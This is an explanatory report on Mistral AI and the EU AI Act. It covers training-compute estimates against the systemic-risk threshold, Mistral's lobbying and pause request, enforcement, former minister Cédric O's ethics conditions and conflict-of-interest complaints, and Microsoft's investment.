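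Large 4 has therefore probably crossed the threshold. However, the estimate implies 47 to 83 trillion training tokens, which is a lot of text, so the chips may have run less efficiently than Epoch's typical range. The model would be under the threshold if they ran below about 20% of their peak, which is possible because sending tokens to different experts slows training. But Mistral added three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the October preview, which the Act counts toward the model's total computation.

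| Model | Released | Training operations | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Over 10^25 if it used more than 41 trillion tokens | Release |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1.5–2.6 × 10^25 (hardware estimate above) | Release |

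Epoch labels both its Mistral estimates low-precision. It derived the figure for Mistral Large from the reported training cost and a cloud company's chip prices, and a small error in either could put the model below the threshold. The two older models have later dates because the law gives extra time to models placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

Neither Mistral nor the Commission has said publicly whether any Mistral model is officially classed as posing systemic risk. Mistral could reasonably argue that Large 4 should not be. Mistral published blind comparisons of coding answers in which graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4 in 78% of cases. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching real software flaws, as Stanciuc reported, and attackers can also use the ability to find and reproduce flaws.

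Mistral's conduct had moved closer to what Article 55 requires. It released Mistral 7B in 2023 with no moderation mechanism. Before publishing the weights of Large 4, it planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities. It reported that the finished model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but users can still train the refusals away. It is unclear whether the law caused the change, since governments and large companies buying a security product would want much the same.

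### From the pause letter to enforcement

In March 2025 Mensch said the regulation was "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He thought the Act was premature and too focused on technology, but he considered fragmented markets and European companies' limited ambition to adopt AI bigger problems.

Four months later, Mistral's founders joined more than 45 business leaders in asking the Commission for a two-year pause. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reported that the pause would have covered the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and those for high-risk uses, due a year later. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". General Catalyst, one of Mistral's Series A investors, had assembled the coalition they belonged to. This is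 clearer evidence of an investor campaigning on the Act than anything from 2023, though the Act was already in force by then.

The request does not flatly contradict Mensch's remark in March, since a company can find a law workable and still want more time to learn what it means. The Commission was presenting the final draft of the Code of Practice the same week as the request, a month before the duties began. But two years was a long delay to request over late guidance.

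Mistral signed the Code in the same month, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a profile of the company. Whatever it thought of the timetable, it had good reason to sign, because the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) explained that the Code is voluntary and that independent experts drafted it.

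The Commission did not grant the pause for general-purpose models, and the duties covering them began on 2 August 2025. The signatories did get most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, and the Commission's updated text marks no changes to Articles 51 or 53.

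In a separate policy paper, Mistral asked the EU to clarify the documentation requirements and "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models. It did not explain what was wrong with the existing threshold of 10^25. It also proposed that new rules apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines were available, which would have turned the complaint behind the pause letter into a general principle.

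Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now order a provider to reduce a model's risks and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw or recall the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that users had already downloaded. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so Mistral's maximum stays at €15 million until its turnover passes €500 million. Application makers can also report model providers to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, which gives Mensch's "second order pressure" some of the legal force it lacked in 2023.

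Early compliance was uneven across the industry. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most training-data summaries were too vague to be useful. Mistral did better than some companies because it published separate summaries for models in the same family, while Google covered whole families in one document. But the researchers struggled to find Mistral's summaries, and the company had not named the crawlers it uses to collect text from the web, although the official template calls for their names. Publishers need a crawler's name to block it specifically.

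## Complaints about a former minister's shares and the Microsoft deal

Two complaints about Mistral continued after the negotiations on the AI Act ended. Critics accused Cédric O, a former digital minister, of using his government contacts to lobby for Mistral, in which he held shares. Microsoft's investment in Mistral, eleven weeks after negotiators reached their deal, also led critics to suspect that the company had fought the rules on foundation models partly to benefit American firms.

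### The conditions on O's private work

O left the government on 20 May 2022. For the next three years he had to submit any new paid work in business to the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which vets the private jobs of former ministers and oversees lobbying in France. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed him to open a consultancy on four conditions.

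| What O had to avoid | Whom it covered | Did it limit his work for Mistral? |
|---|---|---|
| Working for, advising or owning part of certain companies | Companies he had supervised, contracted with or advised on as a minister in the previous three years, and companies closely tied to them | Apparently not, since Mistral did not exist while he was in office |
| Selling services to his former ministries | Economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025; public accounts until 6 July 2023 | Yes |
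| Approaching those ministries, including to lobby them | The same ministries, until the same dates | Yes |
| Approaching former colleagues, including to lobby them | Serving ministers who had been in government with him, and ministerial staff of his time who still held public posts, for three years after they stopped working together | Yes |

O founded the consultancy, Nopeunteo, in July 2022 and is its only shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. Through it he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Philippe Latombe, the centrist deputy who chaired the inquiry into France's digital dependence, gave these details when O testified there, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. The Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research, calls O a "non-executive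 co-founder" in its biography of him.

Corporate Europe Observatory overstated the restrictions on O when it wrote that the HATVP had forbidden him to own shares in tech companies. The HATVP urged him to take particular care with digital companies and suggested that he consult it before investing in one, but it ruled out only investments in companies he had dealt with as a minister. Taking a stake in one of those can be a crime, punishable by three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. It is hard to see how O could have committed it through a company that he and his partners created eleven months after he left office.

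*Portes tournantes*, a study of officials who move into business by the French watchdog Observatoire des multinationales, makes a better-informed objection. It says the HATVP refused to let O join the board of the IT company Atos because the state had supported the company, and that Mistral also received public money, through Bpifrance. But the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) gives a narrower reason. The state had awarded Atos several subsidies in 2021, and O's own office had advised on them. Bpifrance first invested in Mistral a year after O left the government, so the Atos refusal does not show that the HATVP would have had to refuse Mistral too.

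It is less clear whether O should have consulted the HATVP about Mistral in advance. If Mistral was simply a client of his consultancy, the authority had only suggested that he ask, but he was obliged to if co-founding a company counted as a new professional activity. HATVP (2023) considered his request to join the board of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy, but the authority has apparently published no opinion on Mistral. It publishes only some of its opinions, so he may still have asked for one.

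### Did O lobby his former colleagues?

The lobbying conditions applied throughout O's time at Mistral. They covered ministries and officials in Paris but not the EU institutions, so he could run Mistral's EU relations without breaking the conditions. They also did not mention the president, who is not a member of the government under the French constitution. O therefore seems to have been free to lobby both the European Commission and Emmanuel Macron.

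Critics allege that he also changed the French government's position. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits him with a key role in pushing the government to oppose rules for foundation models. If he did this by contacting his old ministry or former colleagues, he broke the conditions. But neither Social Europe nor Corporate Europe Observatory identifies such a contact, and he could have influenced the government through interviews and the open letter he helped to launch.

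The hardest case is his seat on the government's generative AI committee, which he took in September 2023. The committee advised the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, who had been a minister at the same time as O. The HATVP had barred him from "any approach" to such people, but the government had asked for his advice. One could argue that answering an invitation is not an approach, or that the condition was meant to keep a former minister from advising his old colleagues on a matter in which he had a private interest. The HATVP has not publicly said which reading is right.

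### Paper value or cash?

Bloomberg saw a term sheet for the Series A that showed O planned to sell nearly €1 million of shares. He did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and the term sheet does not prove that the sale went ahead.

Corporate Europe Observatory put his gain much higher, writing that his shares had "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". At Mistral's €2 billion valuation, €23 million would be 1.15% of the company. The planned sale would have turned only about 4% of that €23 million into cash, so the figure was almost certainly the paper value of his shares, not money he had received.

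That does not settle the complaint, because an owner of shares worth €23 million has a strong interest in the law that governs the company, whether or not he has sold any. That interest may also have grown, since the other €22 million of shares would have been worth roughly €150 million by September 2026 if O kept them all through every later round and they were diluted like other early holdings. The number he kept is not public.

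Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that French senators had criticised his conflict of interest, but it did not name them or describe what they said.

### "More regulation", and the oath

In 2022, while still a minister, O told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules. The next year he campaigned against the AI Act on behalf of Mistral.

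On 13 May 2026, O told the inquiry under oath that his positions had not changed "one iota", and he offered to send quotations to prove it. He praised much of the Act and said he regretted the delay to its duties for high-risk uses, including products for children, even though those duties would burden his new company, which sells AI education products to parents. He would also accept strict duties for companies with very large numbers of users, but he opposed regulating a technology for its power alone. He said the law forbids hitting people with hammers but does not regulate hammers. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

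This position is coherent, and the 2022 quotation does not contradict it, because O did not specify whether he wanted more regulation of models or of their uses. The quotation is therefore weaker evidence of a reversal than his critics suggest.

His account of the dates is less convincing. He told the inquiry that the negotiations had begun while he was a minister, but that the provisions he objected to "were introduced in September 2023". That is roughly right for the computing threshold, which negotiators took up that autumn, but on 14 June 2023 Parliament had already adopted the broader principle of regulating models regardless of their use. O helped to launch the open letter against the Act about two weeks after that vote, so he was campaigning before the date he gave.

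The date matters because it would put more than a year between O's work as a minister and the disputed rules. But France's Council presidency proposed duties for some general-purpose AI systems in the first half of 2022, and O was a minister for most of that period. He can fairly reply that those duties applied only to systems that might be put to high-risk uses, but general-purpose AI was already being debated.

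He also got the law wrong when he told the inquiry that developers must request authorisation once training passes a certain level of computation. In fact, they must notify the Commission but do not need its permission. He said the threshold was no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, and that he was worried about smaller firms. That makes his 2023 warning about Mistral's survival look exaggerated, though the company was much poorer then and the Act's text was not yet settled.

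### The HATVP's file and the problem of enforcement

In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed to Electron Libre that it had opened a file on O. It has published no result. *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (HATVP, 2024) allowed him to join the board of the digital services company Solocal, and *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (HATVP, 2024) allowed him to found his education company, both with conditions. Neither decision mentioned Mistral or any breach. The HATVP's task in both was to assess the new jobs, so they do not clear him in the Mistral file.

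Latombe raised the case again in February 2026, when a committee of deputies questioned Jean Maïa about his reappointment as president of the HATVP. Without naming O, Latombe described a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in and adviser to a well-known French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions for it. He asked whether the rules suited a sector where privileged information could be so useful (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026).

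Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could ensure that people followed its conditions. He said the HATVP had recently adopted a plan of checks to improve compliance and had also set up a unit to search public sources for signs of breaches. He declined to say whether the law was too permissive. He conceded a weakness in enforcement but made no finding against O.

In *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, had already described the monitoring of such conditions as haphazard and sanctions as very rare. According to Maïa, the HATVP attaches conditions to about 75% of the moves it reviews and forbids fewer than 10%, so the system depends heavily on people obeying conditions that nobody reliably checks. The lack of a sanction is therefore weak evidence that O complied.

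No court or authority has publicly found that O broke the HATVP's conditions, held his Mistral shares unlawfully or committed any other offence, and none has publicly cleared him of the complaints about Mistral.

### The defamation case

O sued one of his critics, Bertrand Burgalat, for defamation over remarks on the business channel BFM Business. Burgalat was president of SNEP, the French record industry's trade body. The Paris criminal court acquitted him on 27 March, according to *The Cédric O vs. Bertrand Burgalat Trial* (Szczepanski, 2026), which places the case within a wider conflict between the cultural industries and developers of generative AI.

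O lost at first instance, but the acquittal does not establish that Burgalat's remarks were true, because French courts can also acquit a defendant who spoke in good faith and had enough basis for the remarks. The court also was not deciding whether O had obeyed the HATVP.

### Microsoft's €15 million

Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership on 26 February 2024. Microsoft invested €15 million and agreed to distribute Mistral's models through its cloud service, and Mistral would train models on Microsoft's servers. At the December valuation, €15 million would have bought about 0.75% of Mistral. Access to Microsoft's business customers may well have been worth more to Mistral than the money.

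The announcement embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as an alternative to American technology. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy said that Mistral's choice the week before had caused a stir in the digital sector, and asked the minister about the company's "renunciation of open source". Mistral had launched its new leading model, Mistral Large, without releasing the weights. Given the plan in the founders' seed memo, this was a smaller change than it seemed.

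The more serious charge was that Microsoft may have lobbied through Mistral. Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies were already discussing their partnership during the AI Act negotiations. He reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed that lobbying by Microsoft, Google and other large companies faded towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs then asked European commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest.

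American companies stood to gain from Mistral's campaign because the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on them, but that doesn't show that they arranged it. If Mistral was already making the case, and was a more sympathetic advocate than Microsoft, then Microsoft had good reason to keep quiet even if the two companies had never spoken.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral had negotiated with Microsoft while lobbying fiercely for looser rules. He is probably right, but "some months" is too vague to show whether the talks began before negotiators settled the Act's main terms on 8 December 2023. If the talks lasted three months, they began in late November, at the height of the dispute over foundation models, but if they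 lasted two, they began after the deal, when the text still needed formal approval.

An overlap would show that Mistral had a commercial interest in Microsoft that officials might have wanted to know about, but not that Microsoft paid for, directed or even requested Mistral's lobbying. Showing that would take evidence such as shared drafts, instructions or a clause in the investment agreement, and none has become public. The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the charge, because O was campaigning against the Act eight months before the partnership, which is earlier than "some months" would normally suggest the talks began.

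The French government denied having known about the deal. If that is true, the prospect of a Microsoft partnership cannot explain France's position in the negotiations. If so, however, the complaint about disclosure is stronger, because France was defending Mistral as an independent European champion without knowing that the company was negotiating with one of the firms it was supposed to challenge.

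Mensch answered the criticism by saying that Mistral remained an independent European company, with Microsoft as a minority investor and a reseller of its models. He also said it would continue to release open-weight models, which it did. The company came to rely less on outside infrastructure for training than critics had feared. O told the inquiry in 2026 that Mistral had invested heavily in its own computing infrastructure because it considered control over it strategic. These facts don't show when the talks with Microsoft began.

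Separately from the lobbying question, competition authorities looked at whether Microsoft had gained power over Mistral. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not acquired material influence over Mistral's policy. The European Commission said it would examine the agreement but appears to have published no decision. Microsoft and Mistral made another agreement in July 2026.
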